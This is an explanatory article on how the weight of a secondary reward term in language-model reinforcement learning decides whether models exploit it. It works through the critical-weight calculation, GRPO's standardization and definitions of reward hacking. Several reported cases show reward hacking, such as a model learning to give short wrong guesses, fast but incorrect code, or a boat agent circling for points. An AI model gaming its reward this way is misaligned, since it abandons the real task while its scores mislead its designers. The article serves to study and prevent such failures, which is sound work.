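# Mixed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: How the Weight of an Exploitable Second Term Changes What Is Learned

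## What a mixed reward is and how its second term gets exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for placing a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

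A mixed reward is a weighted sum of two or more such scores. Usually one score measures how well the model does the task and another measures some other property of the result, such as its length. Mixed rewards are common in training large language models, and a known failure is that the model can learn to get a high second score and stop doing the task.

### Training a language model on a reward

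A system's policy gives the probability that it will take each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). The reward typically arrives only at the end and covers the whole response, so it is simpler to think of the policy as giving a probability to each complete response. If a model gets a certain sum right in 30 out of 100 attempts, its policy gives correct responses to that prompt a total probability of about 0.3.

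Policy-gradient methods change these probabilities directly. The model produces some responses, each response is scored, and an update shifts the model's parameters slightly to make the better responses more probable. One update might move the 0.3 above to 0.31, and training consists of hundreds or thousands of updates. A response's advantage determines how far an update pushes its probability up or down. In its simplest form, the advantage is the response's reward minus the model's average reward on that prompt. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the model averages 0.3, then a correct response has an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one has −0.3.

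Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is, according to Yang and colleagues, one of the two methods that dominate current practice. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, uses their mean reward as the ordinary level, and compares each response's reward with that mean. If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct response is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is called standardization.

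Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models multiplied by a strength β, which the designer sets. The divergence is large when the trained model often produces text that the starting model would almost never have produced. Suppose the starting model gives a certain one-line reply once in a thousand attempts and the trained model gives it every time. The divergence over the whole response is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With a reward that is often at most 1, the penalty is 0.07 at β = 0.01 and 6.9 at β = 1.

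### The second term

The mixed reward with two terms is

R = (1 − w)P + wA

P is the primary reward, which correctly scores the intended task, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A is the secondary reward, which a response can earn without doing the task. The weight w is A's share of the mixture. When each signal is either 0 or 1, a response can earn both rewards, only P, only A, or neither.

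| Outcome | P | A | R | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward earned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secondary reward only | 0 | 1 | w | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Primary reward only | 1 | 0 | 1 − w | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both rewards earned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the shortcut response, which earns the secondary reward but fails the task. A plain sum or average of the two signals gives it the same reward as a correct response that misses the secondary reward.

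Designers add a second term for two main reasons. One is that the primary signal is sparse. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and GRPO samples eight responses, the chance that any of them is right is about 8 percent. In the remaining 92 percent of groups, all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Rewarding partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, can let the model learn from these groups. The other reason is that the designer wants more than correctness. Yang and colleagues list length, format, style, grammar and readability among the properties that published methods have added to the reward, and in programming the extra term may reward speed. They report that current methods typically combine conflicting objectives in a fixed weighted sum, and they warn that each added component gives the policy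 something new to exploit.

### Two cases

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with P = 1 for a correct final answer and A = 1 for a response shorter than 200 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. They compared two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The version trained only on correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens and answered 4. The version trained on correctness and brevity with equal weights responded in 8 tokens, with no working and the wrong answer, 1.

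The table above shows how this can happen. The worked solution is right but a few tokens too long for the brevity reward, so it scores 0.5. The 8-token guess is wrong but short, so it also scores 0.5. However, the guess scores 0.5 every time, whereas an attempt to solve the problem does so only when the reasoning is right. Guessing therefore has the higher average over many samples, and the updates make it more likely.

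The same thing happened across the test set of 1,498 problems, which Li and colleagues had kept out of training. The model trained on the equal mixture gave responses that averaged 9 tokens, all under the limit, and 11.9 percent were correct, against 31.0 percent for the model trained on correctness alone. Pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled responses is correct, was 0.138 for the equal mixture and 0.481 for correctness alone. The takeover is the point at which shortcut responses come to dominate and correctness falls. In these runs, the rate of short responses rose first, and then correctness fell. The fair comparison for the equal-mixture model is the model trained on correctness alone from the same start, not the starting model itself. The starting model got only 6.8 percent right, less than the equal-mixture model got by guessing, probably because its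 responses averaged 479 tokens under a hard limit of 512 and many must have run out of room.

A KL penalty did not help much here. With β = 0.01, every response was still short and 13.5 percent were correct. With β = 1, the shortcut did not appear, but the model learned little and accuracy ended at 7.3 percent. Li and colleagues report only these two strengths, which differ by a factor of 100, so an intermediate value may work better.

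The best-known early case, which predates language-model training of this kind, is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

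By OpenAI's own account, the game did not directly reward progress round the course. Later accounts differ. Yang and colleagues write that the agent earned reward for collecting items and for winning, and Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward on the way to finishing. If OpenAI's account is right, the reward is close to w = 1 in the notation above, with the race missing from it. The boat is then a good example of bonus points displacing a task, but only weak evidence that mixtures fail. The remainder problem is stronger evidence, because the correct answer carried half the weight there and still lost to the other term.

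Google DeepMind adds that a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means roughly that it rewards progress and subtracts the same amount for going back. A boat that circles would then gain no net shaping reward from each lap. A brevity bonus has no such offsetting penalty. It depends on which response the model gives, so it can change which response is best.

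### Meaningless, flawed and legitimate terms

Secondary rewards differ in what the designer would say about them on reflection.

Some second terms have nothing to do with the task. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, planted a hidden reward for words such as "silver" in tasks that asked a model to write prose under stated constraints. Nobody would put such a term into a real product, but it makes a clean experiment because no judge is needed to check whether the word is in the response.

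Others come from a flaw in the scoring program, which rewards something its designer never meant to reward. Li and colleagues imitated such a flaw by giving the secondary reward whenever the final answer was a negative number. Models trained on an equal mixture of the main and secondary rewards learned to give negative answers almost every time, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5 percent of the problems. If someone notices such a flaw, they can repair the grader.

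The brevity reward belongs to a third group, legitimate terms that are easier to earn than correctness. A designer may well want short solutions, since they save money and reading time. Li and colleagues tested another term of this kind in programming, a reward for code that runs in under 60 milliseconds, and there too the equal mixture produced fast programs that were wrong. A designer can't simply delete or correct such a term, because it measures what it should. The problem is how it combines with the primary reward, and the choice of w matters most in practice for terms of this kind.

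### Compatible and incompatible terms

Li and colleagues call two rewards compatible if one response can earn both, and incompatible otherwise. They measure compatibility by η, the chance that a response earns both rewards. They also define the success rate ρ, the chance that an honest attempt earns the primary reward among cases where it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, an honest attempt earns both rewards 10 percent of the time and the primary reward alone in half of the remaining cases, so it is correct 55 percent of the time. A response aimed at the shortcut is correct only in the 10 percent of cases where it earns both rewards.

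Brevity and correctness are compatible. A third version of Qwen3-1.7B, which received the brevity reward only when its answer was right, a method known as gating, solved the 46^925 problem correctly within the limit. To study two incompatible goals, Li and colleagues returned to programming and rewarded code that finished in under 3 milliseconds. They kept only problems whose reference solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input, and they checked that no correct program finished in under 3, so a program can earn the speed reward only by exiting without solving the problem.

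Whether the second term is compatible with a correct response depends on both the reward and the prompt. If a problem's true answer is −7, a correct response also earns the reward for negative answers, but on the 95 percent of problems whose answers aren't negative, no correct response can earn it. The kind of term doesn't determine compatibility. Prime Intellect's word reward is meaningless but compatible with the task, since a model can write what the prompt asks for and include the word "silver".

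Compatible terms can still be exploited, even though the model could earn full marks by satisfying them all at once. In the brevity runs, short correct solutions existed, but the model still settled on bare guesses. On hard problems, a model can't satisfy both terms often enough to earn more than it would from a shortcut that is rewarded every time.

### What counts as exploitation

A secondary reward is being exploited when the mixed reward rises while the outcome the designer wants gets worse. This definition follows *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the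 attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers its true reward from 2 to 1. They also note that both rewards often rise together at first, before the true reward drops, so good early results are weak evidence that a run is safe.

Under this definition, a model exploits the reward only if something gets worse. A model that inserts "silver" into prose that meets every constraint as well as before earns a worthless reward but does not exploit it in this sense, although Prime Intellect counts each appearance of the word as a hack. Calling a behaviour exploitation also does not imply that the model intended it, since the updates favour whatever scores above the group's average.

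Telling exploitation apart from a trade-off the designer has chosen requires knowing what the designer values. Let v be brevity's share of what the designer values, as distinct from the training weight w. Li and colleagues report that training Qwen3-1.7B on correctness alone gave 31.0 percent correct and 11.4 percent short responses, while the equal mixture gave 11.9 percent correct and 100 percent short. For a designer with v = 0.1, the first model is worth 0.29 and the second 0.21, so the mixture did harm. For a designer with v = 0.5, they are worth 0.21 and 0.56, so the mixture produced what the designer wanted. The two models are worth the same at v of about 0.18. Few people who want a mathematics model would value brevity that highly, so it is fair to call this run exploitation.

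The gated model makes an acceptable trade-off. It got 28.2 percent right, slightly less than the model trained on correctness alone, and 55.0 percent of its responses were short. At v = 0.1, its value is 0.31, against 0.29 for the correctness-only model. That is close to a tie, since measurement noise is about two percentage points, and a designer who pays for every token might reasonably choose the gated model.

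## Calculating the weight at which exploitation pays

A secondary reward becomes dangerous when collecting it alone earns more, on average, than attempting the task. For a given prompt, this happens above a certain weight, which a designer can calculate from the success rate ρ.

### The three-action model

Li and colleagues reduce the choice at one prompt to three actions: fail outright, take the shortcut, or make an honest attempt. Each action is a whole way of responding, such as guessing in a few tokens or working through the problem. The table gives the chance of each outcome in terms of the compatibility η and the success rate ρ.

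| Action | Both rewards | Secondary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Under the mixture R = (1 − w)P + wA, these four outcomes pay 1, w, 1 − w and 0. The expected rewards are therefore

shortcut: η + (1 − η)w

honest attempt: η + (1 − η)ρ(1 − w)

and the shortcut's lead is (1 − η)[w − ρ(1 − w)]. For any η below 1, this is positive when w/(1 − w) > ρ, or equivalently when w exceeds the critical weight

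w* = ρ/(1 + ρ)

The weight at which the incentive to take the shortcut begins does not depend on the compatibility η, which cancels because both actions earn the double reward equally often. Raising η weakens the incentive by shrinking the lead, which is a tenth as large at η = 0.9 as at η = 0.

| Success rate ρ | Critical weight w* | Honest attempt's expected reward at w = 0.2, η = 0 (shortcut: 0.2) |
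|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

For hard prompts, the critical weight is almost equal to ρ. Equal weights exceed it whenever ρ is below 1, and a prompt that the model never solves has a critical weight of zero. Li and colleagues calculate that training on the exact gradient of expected reward ends on the shortcut when the weight is above this threshold and on honest attempts when it is below. GRPO does not follow this threshold exactly, especially on hard prompts, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

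The model assumes that a shortcut and an honest attempt are equally likely to earn both rewards. In practice they often aren't. Suppose that an honest attempt is correct with probability c and earns the secondary reward with probability s, while the shortcut is correct with probability g. Switching to the shortcut gains 1 − s of the secondary reward and loses c − g of the primary one, so the shortcut pays when

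w/(1 − w) > (c − g)/(1 − s)

This version needs only measured rates. In the brevity runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained on correctness alone had c = 0.310 and s = 0.114, and the model that had learned to guess had g = 0.119. The ratio is 0.216 and the critical weight is 0.18. This equals the break-even value of v above because the arithmetic is the same.

The critical weight also rises during training, as the model learns to solve problems. The starting model got only 6.8 percent of the problems right, fewer than the trained guesser did. By these figures, guessing would yield more reward than trying to solve the problems at any weight, though the starting model's own guesses may have been worse than the trained guesser's. A weight that is safe for the finished model can therefore be unsafe early in training, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues saw this model collapse even at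 w = 0.1.

### From one prompt to a training set

A designer normally sets one weight for a whole set of prompts with different success rates. The shortcut earns the higher reward on every prompt with ρ below w/(1 − w). In the example set, 30 percent of prompts have ρ = 0.9, 30 percent have ρ = 0.5, 25 percent have ρ = 0.1 and 15 percent have ρ = 0.02, with η = 0 throughout. The third column of the table below gives the accuracy of a policy that takes the higher-reward action on each prompt. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the shortcut earns the higher reward in a different set, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

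| w | Prompts favouring the shortcut | Accuracy | Same share, evenly spread ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 44.8% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 44.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 42.0% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 42.0% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 70% | 27.0% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At w = 0.1, the shortcut yields more reward than trying to solve the problem on 40 percent of the prompts, yet average accuracy has fallen by less than three points. The drop is small because the model switches to the shortcut first on the hardest prompts, which it rarely solved. Those are also the prompts on which it had the most left to learn, so the harm is greater than one would infer from the drop in accuracy.

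Li and colleagues point out that, to be safe on every prompt, a weight must be below the smallest critical weight in the set. Here that is just under 0.02, but it would be zero if the set included even one unsolvable prompt.

This calculation assumes that the policy can treat each prompt separately. If the model instead can't tell hard prompts from easy ones and must respond to them all the same way, only the average success rate, 0.448, matters, and all the prompts switch together at w = 0.31. A real model is probably somewhere in between. It can recognize some hard prompts, but it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of guessing learned on hard prompts may spread to easy ones.

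### Why a small change of weight can switch behaviour

Let p be the probability that the policy takes the shortcut on a prompt. The expected reward is p times the shortcut's expected reward plus (1 − p) times an honest attempt's expected reward. This is linear in p, so the best policy either always takes the shortcut or never does, except at the exact weight where the two expected rewards are equal.

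With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0, the shortcut earns more than an honest attempt once w exceeds 1/3. At w = 0.33 the shortcut earns 0.330 and an honest attempt 0.335, so the best policy always attempts the problem and is right half the time. At w = 0.34 the shortcut earns 0.340 and an honest attempt 0.330, so the best policy is never right. The highest achievable mixed reward rises from 0.335 to 0.340, so someone who watched only that reward would see nothing unusual.

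In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves general versions of both observations. The value of the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, and in a one-step problem it changes by no more than the largest change in any single reward. The best policy is stable only where a single action is strictly best. Where actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them strictly best. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over m tied actions and a small change makes one of them strictly best, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten. These results describe how the optimal policy changes with the reward. A training run takes many small steps, so it can approach the new optimum slowly.

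Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call a weighted sum of rewards a linear scalarization. Li and colleagues describe it as the standard practice in that field, citing a 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues. In 2008, Vamplew and colleagues published a paper on the method's limitations. One limitation, which follows from the straight lines above, is that some compromises are not optimal at any weight.

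In the brevity runs, for example, the gated model has a higher mixed reward than the correctness-only and guessing models for any w between about 0.06 and 0.27. As w increases, the optimum therefore moves from the correctness-only model to the gated model and then to the guessing model, instead of directly from the first to the last. If the gated model had been right only 20 percent of the time with the same share of short responses, it would not have been best at any weight, because a random mix of the other two models would have had the same share of short responses and been correct more often.

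Li and colleagues also point out that classical multi-objective work has a different aim. It treats all the objectives as legitimate and looks for Pareto-optimal ways to trade them off, meaning policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Among the three models above, the guesser is Pareto-optimal because neither of the others is as consistently short, but that doesn't help someone who wanted a mathematics model.

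### If the model could reliably produce the right answer

The critical weights calculated above are all below 0.5 because an honest attempt can fail. At ρ = 1 the critical weight is exactly 0.5. A policy could in principle put all its probability on a single correct response, however hard the problem. A correct response earns at least 1 − w and a shortcut response earns w, so the best single response is a correct one whenever w is below 0.5. If some correct response also earns the secondary reward, it scores 1 and is best at every weight between 0 and 1.

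Recommendations for small bonuses often rely on this idealized case. Xu argues that a length penalty works as a tie-breaker, making the shortest of several equally accurate responses strictly best. This is right for a model that can produce correct answers at will. But if a model solves a problem only once in ten attempts, and trying adds a length penalty larger than a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, the model earns more on average by giving up.

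The KL penalty makes the contrast precise. Xu states the training objective token by token. For whole responses, it is the expected reward minus β times the divergence of the trained model π from the starting model π₀. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another does not change the objective, so R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response y. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

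Now let η = 0, let the starting model give shortcut responses with probability q, and let all its other responses be honest attempts, of which a fraction ρ are correct. Shortcut responses get a factor of exp(w/β) and correct ones get exp((1 − w)/β). After training, the odds of a shortcut response against a correct one are

q/((1 − q)ρ) × exp((2w − 1)/β)

When w is below 0.5, the exponent is negative, so weakening the penalty drives the odds towards zero, even if ρ is tiny. At w = 0.5, the odds do not change from their starting value for any β. When w is above 0.5, shortcuts become more likely than they were at the start.

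This formula assumes that training can raise the probability of correct responses without also raising that of failed attempts. Suppose instead that it can only shift probability between shortcuts and honest attempts, and that ρ stays fixed. The odds are then

q/((1 − q)ρ) × exp((w − (1 − w)ρ)/β)

and the exponent changes sign at the critical weight ρ/(1 + ρ).

Suppose ρ = 0.1, q = 0.01, w = 0.3 and β = 0.05. The starting model gives one shortcut response for every ten correct ones. If training can pick out correct responses, the exponent is −8, and the trained model gives one shortcut response for about 29,500 correct ones. More than 99.9 percent of its responses are correct. With the same reward, penalty and starting model but ρ fixed, the exponent is +4.6. Shortcuts then rise from 1 percent of responses to 50 percent, and accuracy falls from 9.9 to 5.0 percent. Real training lies between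 these cases because it raises ρ, though rarely to 1. Below w = 0.5, training favors the shortcut only because the model can't reliably produce the right answer, so a designer can reduce shortcuts as much by raising ρ, for instance by training on correctness first, as by lowering w.

The second formula also gives a rough estimate of the KL penalty needed. Shortcuts and honest attempts are equally common at a break-even strength of β equal to the shortcut's lead in expected reward divided by ln((1 − q)/q). In the equal-weight brevity runs, the measured rates give a lead of 0.35. The break-even strength would then be about 0.025 if the starting model offered a bare guess once in a million attempts, and about 0.08 if it did so once in a hundred. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that a penalty of β = 0.01 was too weak to stop the shortcut. They also tried β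 = 1, which was so strong that even a policy able to pick out correct responses could have multiplied their odds by only exp(0.5), or 1.65, raising accuracy from 6.8 to about 11 percent. A useful value, if there is one, probably lies a little above the break-even range.

### When the switch counts as hacking

A shortcut that pays is a problem only if the designer loses by it. Skalse and colleagues define this with a pair of policies. Let J(π) be a policy's expected reward in training and J*(π) its expected true reward. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

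J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

Li and colleagues use a stricter condition for what they call multi-reward hacking. Every policy that maximizes the training reward must do worse on the true reward than some policy with a lower training reward.

Under equal weights, with ρ and η below 1, the policy with the highest training reward always takes the shortcut, so the mixture is hacked if honest attempts are worth more to the designer than the shortcut. If only correctness matters, honest attempts are worth (1 − η)ρ more, so the mixture is hacked whenever ρ is above 0. If the true goal is w_P·P + w_A·A, they are worth (1 − η)(ρ·w_P − w_A) more, so the mixture is hacked whenever ρ·w_P exceeds w_A. In an example from Li and colleagues, with w_P = 0.9, w_A = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the shortcut is worth 0.19 to the designer and an honest attempt is worth 0.83.

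This extends to other training weights. If v is again the secondary reward's share of what the designer values, hacking occurs on a prompt when

v/(1 − v) < ρ < w/(1 − w)

When the right-hand inequality holds, the shortcut earns more reward in training than a real attempt, and when the left-hand one holds, it leaves the designer worse off. With v = 0.1 and w = 0.5, both hold for every prompt with ρ between 0.11 and 1, but if w = v, they never hold together. The left-hand inequality also implies that at ρ = 0.02, a designer who really held v = 0.1 would be better off with a short wrong answer than with an attempt that has a 2% chance of success. Few designers would agree. Most probably value brevity only in correct answers, and for them the shortcut is a loss whenever ρ is above 0.

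A small weight is almost never enough to make the mixture unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may mix actions with any probabilities), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This again follows from linearity, because when two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

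For a designer, the critical weight is a more useful test than hackability, which can mean little in practice. With w = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and η = 0, a policy that attempts the task half the time and otherwise fails has a mixed reward of 0.4455 and an accuracy of 45 percent. A policy that attempts the task 49.5 percent of the time and otherwise takes the shortcut has a higher mixed reward, 0.4461, but a lower accuracy, 44.55 percent. The mixture and correctness are therefore a hackable pair, although always attempting the task is still the best policy by a wide margin. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they show that a finite set of policies always allows non-trivial unhackable pairs. For example, if the policy can only always fail, always take the shortcut or always attempt the task, then with η = 0 the mixture and correctness form such a pair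 as long as w is below the critical weight.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the unhackability standard too restrictive. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The negative-answer reward fits this definition well. The starting Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 0.7 percent of the time and correct ones 6.8 percent of the time. If none of the negative answers was correct, the equal mixture had a correlation of about 0.95 with correctness before training. After training on it, pass@4 fell from 0.140 to 0.026. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence against hacking when the starting model rarely takes the shortcut.

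In the brevity run, by contrast, the guessing model was still more accurate than the starting model, so no hacking took place under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though training on correctness alone did far better. Their baseline, the starting model, makes sense when nobody can train on the true reward directly, but here a correctness check was available.

### Added terms that leave the optimum alone

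Some added terms are safe at any weight. A term that depends only on the prompt is safe because it raises the score of every response to that prompt equally. A more useful kind comes from work on shaping rewards for moving agents. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer, but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles and collected the reward again on every approach.

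Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) solved this problem with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value. With γ = 1, a full circle back to the same state earns zero.

For a language model, the states are the successive partial responses, starting from the prompt, s₀. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a response of T tokens add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), since the intermediate terms cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the total is the same only if Φ also has one fixed value, usually zero, at every finished response. Suppose the prompt and all finished responses have a potential of 0, and a promising half-written solution has a potential of 0.4. The model gains 0.4 on reaching the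 halfway point and loses 0.4 on finishing, whether or not the final answer is right. A response cut off at the token limit must also be given a final potential of 0, or the model could keep the 0.4 by never finishing.

A bonus on the finished response breaks this condition. Rewarding brevity, for example, amounts to giving short finished responses a higher potential than long ones.

Genuine potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO as usually applied, with one total reward per response. The shaping total is the same for every response in a group, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. Such shaping can speed up learning only in methods that assign credit to individual steps.

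The condition on finished responses is easy to overlook, as *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Its method, DIVER, rewards a response for differing from the others in its GRPO group, either in its wording or in the formulas it uses. The reward for each token is a change in diversity, and these changes add up to γ^T times the diversity of the finished response. The paper adds λ times this sum to the correctness reward and states a theorem that the optimal policies remain the same for any λ.

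The theorem looks doubtful for this reward because their own simplification leaves a bonus on the finished response. Suppose that γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1 for a prompt, and that an honest attempt has a diversity of 0.1 while an unusual wrong response has 0.9. The wrong response then has the higher expected reward once λ exceeds 0.125. The diversity score also depends on the model's other samples, whereas a potential should be a fixed function of the state.

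Besides relying on the theorem, Hu and colleagues list reward hacking as a separate risk and give the diversity bonus only to correct responses, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being unusual. Leaving the optimum unchanged would not have been enough protection, because that guarantee covers only the end point of perfect optimization, not the policies a finite run passes through on the way. DIVER scored 3.2 points higher than plain GRPO on benchmarks outside its training domain. A term that left every comparison between responses unchanged would have cancelled within each group and could not have produced that gain, so the diversity bonus was evidently working as an ordinary secondary reward.

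## What the training algorithm does to the weight

The critical weight shows which action earns more on average, but GRPO does not optimize exactly for average reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In some groups, this division cancels the designer's weight out of the update.

### Two groups of eight

If w = 0.1 and no response can earn both rewards, a correct response earns 0.9, a shortcut 0.1 and a failure 0. If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and gets one correct answer, three shortcuts and four failures, the mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.287. The correct answer then has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.15)/0.287, or +2.61, while each shortcut has −0.17 and each failure −0.52. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the shortcuts slightly less probable, which is the effect a designer hopes a small weight will have.

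If the sample contains no correct answer, only three shortcuts and five failures, the mean is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.0484, so each shortcut has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. At w = 0.001, the mean and standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, but each shortcut would still get +1.29. The weight doesn't affect these advantages because, when a group contains only two reward values, the difference between them cancels. Li and colleagues show that if K of n responses have the higher value, each of them gets √((n − K)/K) and each of the others gets −√(K/(n − K)).

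The formula also gives rewarded responses a larger advantage when they are rare. In a group of eight, a single shortcut or a single correct answer among seven failures gets √7, or +2.65, the largest advantage possible. On a prompt that the model almost always fails, GRPO therefore reinforces the first shortcut as strongly as the first correct answer, whether w is 0.4 or 0.001.

Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The code published with *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0001. With that addition, the shortcut's +1.29 barely changes at w = 0.1 and drops to about +0.42 at w = 0.0001, so the constant offers no protection at any weight a designer would use.

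Dr.GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table compares the two methods on both groups.

| Response | GRPO, w = 0.1 | GRPO, w = 0.01 | Dr.GRPO, w = 0.1 | Dr.GRPO, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1 correct, 3 shortcuts, 4 failures* | | | | |
| Correct | +2.61 | +2.65 | +0.75 | +0.86 |
| Shortcut | −0.17 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
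| Failure | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| *0 correct, 3 shortcuts, 5 failures* | | | | |
| Shortcut | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.0625 | +0.00625 |
| Failure | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.0375 | −0.00375 |

At w = 0.1, Dr.GRPO gives the lone correct answer 12 times the advantage of a shortcut in the group with no correct answer. GRPO gives it only twice as much.

Dr.GRPO was designed to address a different problem, called difficulty bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more influence than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, gives the example of a group that splits seven to one. Its standard deviation is small, so its advantages are larger than those of an evenly split group, even though the evenly split group carries more information. With a mixed reward, the division also changes the balance between the two rewards.

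According to Li and colleagues, the Dr.GRPO update averaged over all possible groups is (n − 1)/n times the exact gradient of expected reward. The critical weight ρ/(1 + ρ) therefore applies to Dr.GRPO without correction. RLOO compares each response with the mean of the *other* responses in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantage differs from Dr.GRPO's only by a constant factor, so the same critical weight applies to RLOO.

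GRPO's usual formula also divides by the number of tokens in the response. In the 46^925 example, the worked solution had 205 tokens and the guess had 8. If both had the same positive advantage, the push on each token of the guess would be about 26 times as large as the push on each token of the solution. This favours any shortcut that produces a short response. Dr.GRPO divides by a constant instead, which removes this effect too.

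### How often the weight disappears

The weight cancels when a group contains shortcuts and failures but no correct answer. If all eight responses are honest attempts, the chance that none is correct is (1 − ρ)^8, which is 0.43 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.06 at ρ = 0.3. Shortcuts make a group without a correct answer more likely, because they leave fewer honest attempts. With three shortcuts and five honest attempts, the chance rises to 0.59 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.17 at ρ = 0.3.

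These groups can reverse the direction of training. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, which is below the critical weight of 0.09, and the model almost always makes honest attempts. In a group with one shortcut and seven honest attempts, the shortcut's average advantage under Dr.GRPO is −0.04, so the shortcut dies out. Under GRPO, all seven honest attempts fail 48 percent of the time, and the shortcut's advantage is then +2.65. When at least one succeeds, the shortcut's advantage is negative but usually small, about −0.24 with one success. Its average advantage is +1.10, so GRPO makes the shortcut more common even though it receives less reward on average than an honest attempt on that prompt.

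Training on correctness alone does not have this problem, because a group of eight wrong answers produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the main variants by what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Hard prompts often produce such groups. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones.

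With a secondary reward for short answers, a group of wrong answers in which some are short has a reward standard deviation above zero, so DAPO's filter keeps the group, and the model can learn only to be short from it. Designers often add a second term because correctness gives no signal on hard prompts, but on those prompts GRPO applies the second term at full strength regardless of w.

### Equal weights

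Li and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the probability of the shortcut tends to 1 under GRPO's average update in the three-action model with one prompt. The theorem assumes that ρ and η are both below 1 and that the starting policy gives each action a positive probability. It holds for any group size of at least two and any positive step size. It covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one reward higher than none, and scores both at least as high as one.

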